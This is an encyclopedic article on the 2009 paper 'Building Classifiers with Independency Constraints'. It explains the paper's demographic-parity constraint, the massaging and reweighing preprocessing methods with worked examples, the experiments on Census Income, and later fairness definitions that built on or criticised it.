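# Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy's "Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints" (2009)

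## The problem the paper posed and its independency constraint

*Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (2009) is a six-page machine learning paper by Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy of Eindhoven University of Technology. It concerns programs that learn from past decisions about people and then make similar decisions about new people. The goal was to keep such a program accurate while making its decisions statistically independent of one chosen attribute, such as a person's sex. Later researchers call this condition demographic parity. The paper is among the earliest in what is now the field of fairness-aware machine learning.

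The paper appeared at a workshop on "domain driven" data mining, held in Miami on 6 December 2009 alongside the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining. Data mining is the automated search for patterns in large datasets. In DDDM 2009's *Call for Papers* (2009), the organisers asked for ways to build domain knowledge and social and organisational constraints into that search. The paper fitted the theme because it dealt with a social constraint, and IEEE (2009) printed it third in the workshop's part of the proceedings. Calders was an assistant professor at Eindhoven from 2006 to 2012 and supervised Kamiran's doctorate, which Kamiran finished in October 2011. In Eindhoven University of Technology's *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Pechenizkiy, by then professor of data mining there, described that thesis as the first on fairness-aware machine learning.

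A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to a case. Here the label is either +, the outcome a person wants, such as being hired, or −. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training data, which are past cases with their attributes and recorded labels. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier's label matches the recorded one. Researchers measure it on cases not used in training, because a classifier could score perfectly on the training data by memorising them.

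### The employment bureau and the redlining effect

Suppose an employment bureau wants to use its years of records on job candidates to automate part of its matching of people to jobs. It counts a match as a success if the company hired the applicant. For higher board posts, however, the companies have systematically favoured white men. A classifier trained on these records will learn that preference and apply it to new applicants. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011), the journal paper that grew out of the 2009 work, says the labels in such a case only partly represent the task. The bureau wants to model the companies' interest in a profile, excluding any part of that interest related to sex or race.

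Deleting sex and ethnicity from the records before training does not solve the problem, because other attributes carry much of the same information. If most people in a district belong to one ethnic minority, a classifier that uses postcodes can treat that minority differently without any record of ethnicity. Kamiran and Calders called the dependency that remains after deletion the "redlining effect". According to Custers (2013), in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, the word comes from companies' practice of marking neighbourhoods with a red line on a map and refusing to invest or sell services there, which harmed black inner-city residents. Custers also reports that a Dutch project on building legal rules into data mining, which began in October 2009, ran into the same obstacle, and that things proved "far more complicated than everyone initially thought".

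Deleting the sensitive attribute is still an appealing approach. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls it "fairness through unawareness" and describes it as the folk theory of fair machine learning. But deletion can fail to meet legal requirements. Kamiran and Calders point to the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which covers less favourable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex". The Act therefore still applies to an employer who removes the sex column but selects on such a characteristic.

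The 2009 paper covers any "unjustified" dependency between an attribute and the label, such as one caused by biased employers or by combining data from sources with different labelling criteria. The journal paper gives a medical example. Researchers survey patients in different regions with vague questions, such as whether the patient is anxious, and the one who covers the Eindhoven hospitals says yes more readily than the others. A classifier trained on the pooled surveys will associate Eindhoven with anxiety. Although nobody has discriminated against anyone, the remedy is again to require that predictions not depend on the attribute, here the region.

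Anyone who imposes that requirement is judging that the gap between regions more probably reflects different labelling habits than different patients, as Kamiran and Calders openly acknowledge. The data alone cannot show whether this is true, since a region with more anxious patients and a region with an interviewer who applies the label more readily can produce identical records.

### Dependency and independence

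To state the requirement exactly, let B be the sensitive attribute and b the value that marks the disadvantaged group, for instance B = sex and b = female. The dependency is the rate of positive labels outside that group minus the rate inside it:

dependency = P(+ | B ≠ b) − P(+ | B = b)

In this formula, a dataset's labels are the recorded ones, and a classifier's labels are the ones it assigns to a set of cases. The independency constraint requires the classifier's dependency to be zero.

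The authors illustrate the measure with ten job applicants:

| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Native | University | Board | + |
| M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
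| F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| F | Native | High school | Board | + |

Four of the five men and two of the five women got the job, so the dependency on sex is 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%.

The same ten people can show a redlining effect. Suppose we remove the sex column and use a classifier based only on job type, which gives each applicant the most common label for that type: + for board and healthcare, − for education. It matches nine of the ten recorded labels. But all three applicants for education jobs are women, so it accepts all five men but only two of the five women. Even without using sex, the classifier has a dependency of 60%, higher than in the records it learned from.

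Kamiran and Calders chose to measure discrimination as a difference in rates because it makes statistical sense and is easy to read. They point to how a statistician would test for sex discrimination in hiring. The usual test statistic is the difference between the two hiring rates divided by an estimate of its sampling error. The test shows whether a gap is likely to be real, and the difference shows how large it is. They concede that one could defend a ratio on similar grounds (here 1/2, since women succeed half as often as men), or a measure from information theory.

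When B and the label each have two values, zero dependency is equivalent to statistical independence. Suppose a share q of people are in the disadvantaged group and both groups receive + at the same rate r. The overall rate of + is then qr + (1 − q)r = r. The share of people who are in the disadvantaged group and receive + is qr, which equals P(B = b) × P(+). The other three combinations of group and label factor in the same way, so B and the label are independent. Conversely, if B and the label are independent, the rate of + within each group equals the overall rate, so the difference between the groups is zero.

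The equivalence holds only when both variables are binary. When B has more than two values, the paper merges all values other than b into a single comparison group, which can hide large differences between the merged groups. Suppose three ethnic groups of equal size have positive rates of 50%, 80% and 20%, and b is the first. The other two average 50%, so the dependency is zero, even though their rates differ by 60 percentage points.

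The constraint can also hide unequal treatment of subgroups. A firm with equal numbers of black and white applicants of each sex could satisfy the constraint for sex by hiring 40% of the men and 40% of the women, yet hire 60% of the white women and 20% of the black women. Adding a constraint on ethnicity may not help. If the firm hires 60% of the black men and 20% of the white men, it hires 40% of each ethnic group overall, and still only 20% of the black women. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, describe a lender whose records show no sex discrimination in general, but that hardly ever considers older women good enough for a car loan. Those records would already satisfy an independency constraint on sex alone.

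### Three assumptions

The task is to find a classifier with high accuracy and zero dependency. Many classifiers have zero dependency, including a useless one that rejects everybody. Three assumptions narrow the choice, and Kamiran and Calders give their reasons for them in the journal paper.

Under assumption A1, the aim is to find the most accurate classifier among those with zero dependency. This aim is odd if the records are biased, because accuracy then means agreement with labels that are partly wrong. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy concede that it "may be debatable", but argue that any other measure would need a theory of which people the records mislabel, and would favour methods that share that theory. They think the case for accuracy is clear where the labels are correct and the sensitive attribute merely stands in for something missing from the data. For example, a bank that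 cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss may be tempted to use ethnicity as a clue. Their defence is practical, and Calders later came to doubt the assumption.

Under assumption A2, the finished classifier cannot use B to make predictions, although the learning algorithm may use B during training. One reason is legal. A classifier that uses a person's sex could cancel the old bias by openly favouring women, and whoever acts on its output may be held responsible for that "reverse discrimination". The other reason is consistency, since it seems contradictory to use an attribute to ensure that decisions do not depend on it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML’s impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, named such methods "disparate learning processes".

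A2 restricts the classifier's inputs, while the independency constraint restricts its predictions, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. The job-type rule above doesn't use sex, yet it has a dependency of 60%. A bank could instead set separate pass marks for men and women so that equal shares pass; this classifier uses sex but has zero dependency. Lipton and colleagues call the two faults treatment disparity, where a system formally treats groups differently, and impact disparity, where outcomes differ between groups even without intent. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that A2 rules out the classifiers with the best theoretical balance of accuracy and dependency, because those use separate pass marks, and they treat these classifiers as an upper limit to approach.

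Assumption A3 keeps the overall share of positive predictions close to the share of positive labels in the data, because a bank has only so much to lend and a university only so many places. Six of the ten applicants have a +, so a classifier that satisfies both A3 and the constraint would accept three men and three women.

A theorem in the journal paper gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy when dependency is reduced in a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every recorded label. Without A3, removing one percentage point of dependency lowers accuracy by as many points as the smaller group's share of the population. With A3, the loss is twice the product of the two groups' shares. For groups of equal size both formulas give 1/2, so removing the 40% dependency among the ten applicants lowers accuracy by 20 points, as one man loses his + and one woman gains one. If the disadvantaged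 group is a fifth of the population, the loss per point of dependency removed is 0.20 points without A3 and 0.32 with it. The smaller loss requires changing decisions only in the small group, which is impossible when the number of places is fixed, because every additional acceptance there requires a rejection elsewhere.

### Earlier work in Pisa and Eindhoven

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini studied discrimination in data mining before Calders and his co-authors did. *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008) showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available, and it formulated redlining precisely. Unlike Calders and his co-authors, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini searched for discriminatory rules, meaning if-then patterns that place a disproportionate burden on a protected group.

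An invented example from Ruggieri and colleagues shows how the search works. Suppose 25% of all New Yorkers in a lender's records have a bad credit rating, but 75% of black New Yorkers do. Adding race to the rule that New Yorkers have bad credit triples its confidence, the share of matching cases for which the rule's conclusion holds. An analyst who has set the limit of lawful discrimination at a factor of three would flag the new rule. Now suppose the records omit race but show that 95% of people in one neighbourhood have a bad rating, and the analyst knows from the census that 80% of its residents are black. At most 5 residents in 100 have a good rating, so even if all five are black, at least 75 of the 80 black residents, or 94%, have a bad one. The analyst can therefore work out, without knowing any borrower's race, that the rate for black residents is at least about 3.7 times the city's.

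This kind of search can find the older women who cannot get car loans, whom a single overall difference between men and women would miss. It produces a list of suspect patterns in past decisions, whereas the Eindhoven group wanted a classifier for future ones. But Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, also looked for discrimination in classifiers trained on biased data, and when a classifier was made of explicit rules, they corrected the confidence of the discriminatory rules.

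The December 2009 paper acknowledges an earlier source for the idea of requiring independent predictions, *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009), which was presented at a conference in Karachi that February. Kamiran and Calders had begun the work in 2008, according to *Fairness-aware AI*, a project page from DAI, Pechenizkiy's present research group at Eindhoven. The Karachi paper is about discrimination throughout. It introduced massaging, which changes as few training labels as possible to make the data unbiased, and tested it on credit approvals.

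The December paper, with Pechenizkiy as third author, widened the problem from discrimination to unjustified dependencies of any origin and changed its vocabulary to match, though the journal paper went back to "discrimination". The December paper also extended massaging and added a second method, reweighing, which leaves every label unchanged and adjusts only the weight of each training example.

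## Massaging and reweighing: how they work and what tests found

Massaging and reweighing both alter the data before training. Each removes the dependency between the sensitive attribute and the labels, keeps the overall share of positive labels the same, and passes the result to an ordinary learning algorithm. Both methods use the sensitive attribute only to prepare the data, so the classifier can make predictions without it, as assumption A2 requires. The hope is that these predictions will have little or no dependency on the sensitive attribute.

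### Massaging

To choose which labels to change, massaging first trains a ranker, a model that orders people by their estimated probability of a positive label. The ranker learns from the biased data, so it would be unacceptable as the final classifier, but it shows which people are close to the line between + and −. The method then has four steps:

1. List the people in the disadvantaged group who have a −, from the highest score down.
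2. List the people outside that group who have a +, from the lowest score up.
3. Change the labels of the first M people on each list.
4. Train a classifier on the changed data.

The number M follows from the definition of dependency. Let n(b) be the size of the disadvantaged group, n(not b) the number of people outside it and n the total. Changing M labels on each list lowers the favoured group's positive rate by M / n(not b) and raises the other group's by M / n(b). The dependency therefore falls by M × n / (n(b) × n(not b)), and it reaches zero when

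M = dependency × n(b) × n(not b) / n

If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slight dependency in the other direction.

For the ten job applicants in the previous section, M = 0.40 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The ranker is Naive Bayes, a simple model that treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence about the label. It gives the three rejected women scores of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the four successful men 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. The woman at 40% and the man at 69% swap labels, so three of the five people in each group now have a +. Choosing people near the decision boundary keeps the loss of accuracy small, because the ranker's predictions are least certain there.

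In this example, the swap has the side effect of raising the dependency on ethnicity from 58% to 100%. The man who loses his + is the only non-native applicant who had one, and the woman who gains one is a native. Before massaging, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives had a +. Afterwards, all the natives have one and none of the non-natives do. We can't tell from ten invented applicants how often this happens, but Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, warned that removing discrimination by sex may introduce discrimination by age.

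### Reweighing

To set the weights, reweighing sorts people into four cells by group and label. Everyone in a cell gets the same weight, which is the share of people who would be in that cell if group and label were independent, divided by the share who are actually there:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% have a +. Under independence, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants would be women with a +, but only 20% are, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The other cells work the same way:

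| Cell | People | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, − | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, + | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, − | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

The weighted positive rate is now 3/5 in both groups. The single rejected man has as much weight as the three rejected women together, so the method can depend heavily on a few people when a cell is small. Reweighing also has a side effect on ethnicity here, though a smaller one than massaging has. The weighted dependency on ethnicity is about 70%.

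In the 2009 paper, the authors used the weights for resampling. They drew a new training set at random from the old one, with replacement, and a person's weight determined their chance of being drawn. In the journal paper, Kamiran and Calders passed the weights directly to the learning algorithm. This is easy for any method that works by counting, since it can add up weights instead of counting people. They kept resampling for algorithms that cannot use weights, and added a variant called preferential sampling, which uses a ranker to decide whom to duplicate or drop. With the ten applicants, it would drop the woman and man whose labels massaging swaps, and duplicate the successful woman with the lowest score and the one rejected man.

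Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) showed in *How to be fair?* that, within each group, the weights multiply everyone's odds of a + by the same factor. For women in the example the factor is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 3 to 2. For men it is 0.75 / 2 = 0.375, which turns 4 to 1 into 3 to 2. This correction would be appropriate if the labels were right but successful women had been less likely to enter the records, or successful men more likely. Massaging treats the labels as wrong, but Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing implicitly assumes selection bias, where whether people appear in the data depends on their characteristics.

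### Why clean training data may not be enough

Neither method controls the final predictions. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a degree, and that everyone with a degree has a + and nobody else does. The dependency is 40%. Reweighing gives women with a + a weight of 2 and men with a + a weight of 0.67, so both groups have a weighted positive rate of 40%. But the rule "accept people with a degree" makes no mistakes on the original data, so it makes none with any positive weights and remains the best classifier. New applicants have no weights, and if they resemble the old ones, the rule will accept 60% of the men and 20% of the women.

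Massaging can fail on the same data. M is 20, so 20 women without a degree gain a + and 20 men with a degree lose their +. If the degree is the only attribute besides sex, 60 of the 80 people with degrees still have a + and 100 of the 120 others still have a −. A classifier that cannot use sex will therefore learn the same rule as before. Massaging can do better when there are more attributes, because the people near the decision boundary may then share traits that a classifier can learn.

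This case is extreme, but in general both methods balance groups against labels and leave intact the link between groups and the other attributes. Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that preprocessing gives no guarantee about discrimination in the final classifier. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) measured the training data and found that reweighing brought the difference in positive rates to exactly zero in all three datasets. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) measured predictions instead. In its tests on fixed datasets, reweighing reduced unfairness in most cases and came second among the compared methods in 9 of 16, but the improvement was not substantial and the gap in positive rates did not close.

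### The Eindhoven experiments

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy tested their methods in 2009 on 16,281 people from Census Income, a public dataset also known as Adult. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the positive label, from attributes such as age, education and occupation. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and the dependency in the data was 19.13%.

Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part had served as the test. They cleaned only the training parts. Testing on cleaned data would have hidden the failure described above. The classifiers included Naive Bayes, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Decision trees sort people by a series of questions. Nearest-neighbour classifiers give a new person the most common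 label among the most similar people in the training data. The researchers also used Naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour models as rankers for massaging.

Massaging greatly reduced the dependency but did not remove it. For one nearest-neighbour classifier, the dependency fell from 16.76% to 4.98%. Reweighing generally did less well than massaging. Both gave a better balance of accuracy and dependency than deleting the sex attribute and then, one at a time, the attributes most closely correlated with it.

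The journal paper repeated the work on all 48,842 people in Census Income and on other datasets. Kamiran and Calders first measured the redlining effect by training a decision tree on unaltered data with and without the sensitive attribute:

| Dataset | Dependency with the attribute | Dependency without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
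| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

Removing sex from the Census Income data made no real difference to the dependency. One likely reason is that the dataset's family relationship attribute includes the values "husband" and "wife". In the Dutch census, removing sex halved the dependency, so the size of the redlining effect depends heavily on which other attributes are in the data.

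Preferential sampling and massaging gave the best results on Census Income. With preferential sampling, the decision tree's dependency fell from 16.48% to 3.32% and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. A rule that assigns everybody to the lower income class is already right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy gain over that rule. For a nearest-neighbour classifier with seven neighbours, dependency fell from 17.93% to 0.11%.

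The choice of classifier matters because some are more sensitive than others to changes in the training data. Kamiran and Calders tested this by combining massaging with nearest-neighbour classifiers that used between 1 and 19 neighbours. Accuracy and dependency both rose with the number of neighbours. A classifier with one neighbour copies that neighbour's label, even if massaging has changed it, whereas with 19 neighbours the unchanged labels can outvote a changed one. They recommend sensitive classifiers when low dependency is the priority, and more stable ones when accuracy is.

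### Tests with known labels

The Eindhoven experiments scored predictions against the recorded labels, as assumption A1 requires. They could not show whether the methods brought decisions closer to what people deserved, or who was made worse off. Later researchers have used data with known correct labels.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied what reweighing does when the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. They had medical predictions in mind, where a positive label means that a patient has a condition and a missed case may go untreated. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six scenarios, which varied the size of one group and how common the condition was in it. In the most informative scenario, the condition affected 13.5% of a minority that made up 20% of the population, and 10% of everyone else.

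With logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, reweighing cut the gap in positive predictions in that setting from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But the share of the minority's true cases that the classifier missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The two groups' rates of missed cases moved closer together, which would normally count as fairer, but about three-quarters of that change came from the minority doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so someone checking only accuracy and the gap between groups would see no harm. The minority's rate of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried.

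Reweighing multiplies each group's odds by a different factor, which explains both the harm and the remaining gap. The weights pull each group towards the overall base rate, which is close to the larger group's, so the smaller group moves further. In this setting, they multiply the minority's odds by about 0.77 and everyone else's by about 1.08, which offsets the 1.4-fold difference between the groups' overall odds. But among people with the same other attributes, members of the minority had twice the odds of the condition, so a factor of about 1.4 (2 / 1.4) remains after reweighing.

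Reweighing helped the minority when it had the lower base rate, cutting its rate of missed cases by 11.2 points. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that if doctors diagnose the condition less often in a minority, its recorded base rate will be too low, and reweighing may correct that error. Their simulations differ from the 2009 problem because the classifiers could use group membership, and no other attribute was related to it. Deleting group membership would therefore have removed the systematic gap, so the results do not show how the harms of reweighing would be distributed where there is a redlining effect.

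*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a comparable test of massaging and presents a rival method that explicitly models how the labels became biased. Its experiments trained classifiers on biased data and scored them against unbiased labels. On simulated data, massaging and the other established methods generally equalised the groups' positive rates, but their accuracy was limited. When part of the difference between the groups was legitimate, they removed that part too. The rival method was more accurate and better at preserving legitimate differences, but it had a considerable advantage because the experimenters gave it the rate at which labels had been biased.

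The same work used data with real human bias, from an experiment in which Lenders and Calders asked people to predict whether students would pass an exam and primed them against male students. The established methods scored worse than the rival method when judged against the actual exam results, but appeared better when judged against the biased predictions. This is direct evidence for the doubt about assumption A1, that accuracy against biased labels can favour the wrong method.

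Favier and colleagues tested reweighing on simulated data in which the two groups originally had equal positive rates. They added increasing amounts of bias, trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), and scored it on the unbiased data. As their analysis had predicted, reweighing did not correct label bias. It also fell short on selection bias, which it should be suited to correct. They could not explain this second result from theory, and suggested that random forests may respond less to weights than other classifiers do.

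### Census Income as a benchmark

Much of the evidence for both methods comes from the Census Income dataset, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the data to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. They knew of no earlier work on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset than *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (2009). More than 300 other works had followed by 2021.

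Ding and colleagues mainly criticise the $50,000 income threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and only about 11% of women earned more than $50,000. Predicting that no woman did is therefore right about 89% of the time, and an ordinary classifier is more accurate for women (92.7%) than for the whole dataset (85%). Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with exact incomes and found that equalising positive rates reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. They tested three other methods, not massaging or reweighing, but their result gives reason to doubt that the accuracy losses in the Eindhoven experiments would stay small at a threshold nearer the median income.

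Ding and colleagues found that results also varied by US state in newer census data. Adjusting classification thresholds to equalise positive rates between racial groups lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A classifier that met the constraint in one state could violate it in another.

The people in the dataset do not match the US population either, since only a third of them are women. The Census Bureau supplied a weight for each person to make the survey representative, but Kamiran and Calders left that column out, following the dataset's documentation. Their 19.45% dependency therefore applies only to the people in the dataset.

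The data also can't show how much of that dependency is unjustified. *Causal Humility* (2026) points out that Census Income has no direct record of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education and jobs, all of which may affect income. In its tests, different methods of inferring causes from the same data supported different explanations of the income differences.

Researchers continue to use the dataset anyway. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies, more than any other dataset, with German Credit second at 37. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (November 2026) used it for its experiments and described it as "arguably the most studied benchmark dataset" in machine learning.

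## From the independency constraint to demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a classifier to give positive labels to each group at the same rate. Let Ŷ be the label that the classifier predicts, with 1 for + and 0 for −, and let 0 and 1 stand for the two values of B. The condition from 2009 and the modern one are then:

- Independency constraint: P(+ | B ≠ b) − P(+ | B = b) = 0
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | B = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B = 1)

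Moving one term across the equals sign turns the first line into the second, so they are the same condition. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define demographic parity this way in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and the first paper they cite as an example of it is the December 2009 paper. The 2009 paper therefore stated demographic parity in full, under the name "independency constraint".

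The condition has since been given many names. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. "Group fairness" is ambiguous, because many researchers now use it for any condition that compares statistics across groups.

The problem surrounding the condition did change. The 2009 paper combined the condition with the three assumptions about accuracy (A1), predicting without B (A2) and the overall share of positive predictions (A3). Demographic parity by itself includes none of these assumptions.

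### Later formulations

Calders soon dropped A2. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), he and Sicco Verwer tried three ways of making the predictions of Naive Bayes, the simple model used as a ranker in the massaging example, independent of a sensitive attribute. One changes the model's probability of a positive decision, another trains a separate model for each group and balances the two, and the third adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without bias.

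Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, describe how the balancing works. The model keeps a count of people for each combination of group and label, and the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure the dependency of the model's predictions, and stop if it is zero or less.
2. If the model gives out fewer positive labels than the training data contain, shift some of the disadvantaged group's count from − to +. Otherwise, shift some of the favoured group's count from + to −.
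3. Recalculate the model's probabilities from the new counts.

This resembles massaging, but its stopping rule is based on the predictions, whereas massaging stops once the training labels have no dependency. It therefore addresses the main weakness of cleaning the data, but it has to use B for every new case. According to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), the work won a Test of Time award, and the award's chairs called it "ahead of the current trend on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI".

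In 2011 and 2012, Kamishima and his co-authors instead added a penalty to the quantity that logistic regression minimises during training. The penalty grows with the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other and is zero when they are independent. The user decides how heavily to weigh the penalty against accuracy, so some dependency can remain.

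It can also remain for a less obvious reason, which the 2017 paper investigates. Suppose a model gives every woman a 45% probability of a +, half the men 80% and the other half 10%. Both groups average 45%, so labels drawn at random with these probabilities would be independent of sex. But a classifier normally gives a + to everyone above 50%, so it would accept half the men and no women. Kamishima and colleagues call independence of the randomly drawn labels "model-based" and independence of the classifier's decisions "actual". When they changed two existing methods, including their own penalty, to aim for actual independence, fairness improved greatly. They think this explains why Calders and Verwer's older method did so well, since it checks the decisions themselves.

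The name "statistical parity" appears in Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They define it with a margin ε, as a limit on the total variation distance between the outcomes of two groups. With only two outcomes and positive rates p and r, that distance is

½ (|p − r| + |(1 − p) − (1 − r)|) = |p − r|

which is the size of the dependency. Setting ε to zero gives the 2009 condition, and the definition also covers decisions with more than two outcomes, such as which of several advertisements to show.

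Dwork and colleagues considered statistical parity inadequate as a general definition of fairness. They mainly proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment, using an agreed measure of similarity for the task. They proved that this produces near-parity when the groups are similar. For example, if the members of two equally large groups can be paired so that partners are on average 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, the groups' positive rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points. For groups that differ more, they proposed imposing parity by matching each member of the disadvantaged group to members of the other group, keeping the matches as close as possible while spreading them evenly over that group. Members of the disadvantaged group then receive the same treatment as their matches.

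American employment law suggested a ratio instead of a difference. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose hiring requirements, an intelligence test and a high school diploma, disadvantaged black applicants without mentioning race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb is that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015), in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, turned this "80% rule" into a definition:

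disparate impact exists if P(+ | minority) / P(+ | majority) ≤ 0.8

When the rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0, so the two measures agree. Otherwise they can rank cases differently. Rates of 50% and 42% differ by 8 points and pass the rule with a ratio of 0.84, while rates of 5% and 2% differ by 3 points and fail it with a ratio of 0.4. The choice of measure matters most when few people get the positive label. Feldman and colleagues also compare each minority with the majority separately, which avoids merging several groups into one. They note that failing the rule isn't illegal in itself, since an employer can plead business necessity.

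Their theory makes it possible to measure the redlining effect before training a classifier. Suppose a hiring rule accepts 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap just large enough to fail the test. Guessing that everyone accepted is a man and everyone rejected is a woman would be wrong for 50% of the men and 40% of the women, an average error of 45%. So if no method can predict sex from the other attributes with an average error of 45% or less, no rule that is based on those attributes and accepts 40% of women can fail the test.

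To remove disparate impact, Feldman and colleagues change the non-sensitive attributes, which massaging and reweighing leave unchanged, and keep the original labels. Each person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the value at that rank in a common distribution. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both receive 625. The classifier does not use sex as an input, but the repair requires knowing the sex of each new applicant.

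A full repair lowered accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy separately for people with positive and negative labels and averaged the two, so that guessing scores 50%. This average fell from about 74% to 72% on Census Income, and from about 72% to 50% on German Credit with age as the sensitive attribute.

In *Learning Fair Classifiers* (2015), Zafar, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to satisfy the 80% rule without using B for new cases, which brings back assumption A2. The rule's ratio is awkward to build into training, because small changes to a classifier often change no one's decision and so leave the ratio unchanged. They replaced it with the covariance between B and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the line between + and −. Training then minimises the usual error while keeping this covariance between −c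 and c, where the user chooses the limit c.

If q is the share of people in the disadvantaged group, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average distances. A covariance of zero therefore means the averages are equal, but the positive rates can still differ, as the example with the women at 45% showed. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, smaller covariances did go with more equal rates.

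Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity. It requires predictions to be independent of B among people with the same true label. With two labels, the groups must have equal true positive rates (the share of people whose true label is + who are predicted +) and equal false positive rates (the share of the others who are predicted +). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro enforce either condition after training, by choosing cut-offs for each group and, where necessary, making some decisions at random.

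The ten job applicants show how zero dependency differs from equalized odds. A classifier that reproduces every recorded label accepts four men and two women. If those labels are right, it satisfies equalized odds, because it makes no errors in either group, but its dependency is 40%. Rejecting one of those men and accepting one more woman brings the dependency to zero. Equalized odds then fails, because the classifier accepts only three of the four deserving men but both deserving women.

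| Work | Quantity compared | Exact or with slack | Where enforced | B used when predicting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy | Difference in positive rates | Exact in the training data | Data (labels or weights) | No |
| Calders and Verwer | Difference in positive rates | Aims at zero | After training | Yes |
| Kamishima and colleagues, 2011–2012 | Mutual information | Slack, set by the penalty's weight | Training | Yes |
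| Dwork and colleagues | Difference in outcome rates | Slack of ε | Optimisation of the decisions | Yes |
| Feldman and colleagues | Ratio of positive rates | Slack down to 0.8 | Data (other attributes) | Yes, to repair the attributes |
| Zafar and colleagues | Covariance with distance from the boundary | Slack of c | Training | No |
| Hardt and colleagues | True and false positive rates | Exact | After training | Yes |

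### Who drew on the 2009 paper

Similarity between these conditions does not show that one led to another. Feldman and colleagues clearly knew the December 2009 paper, though, because they cite it for changing labels, weighting examples and formalising the trade-off between fairness and usefulness. They present their own repair as an alternative to the first two methods. Hardt and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the condition they reject.

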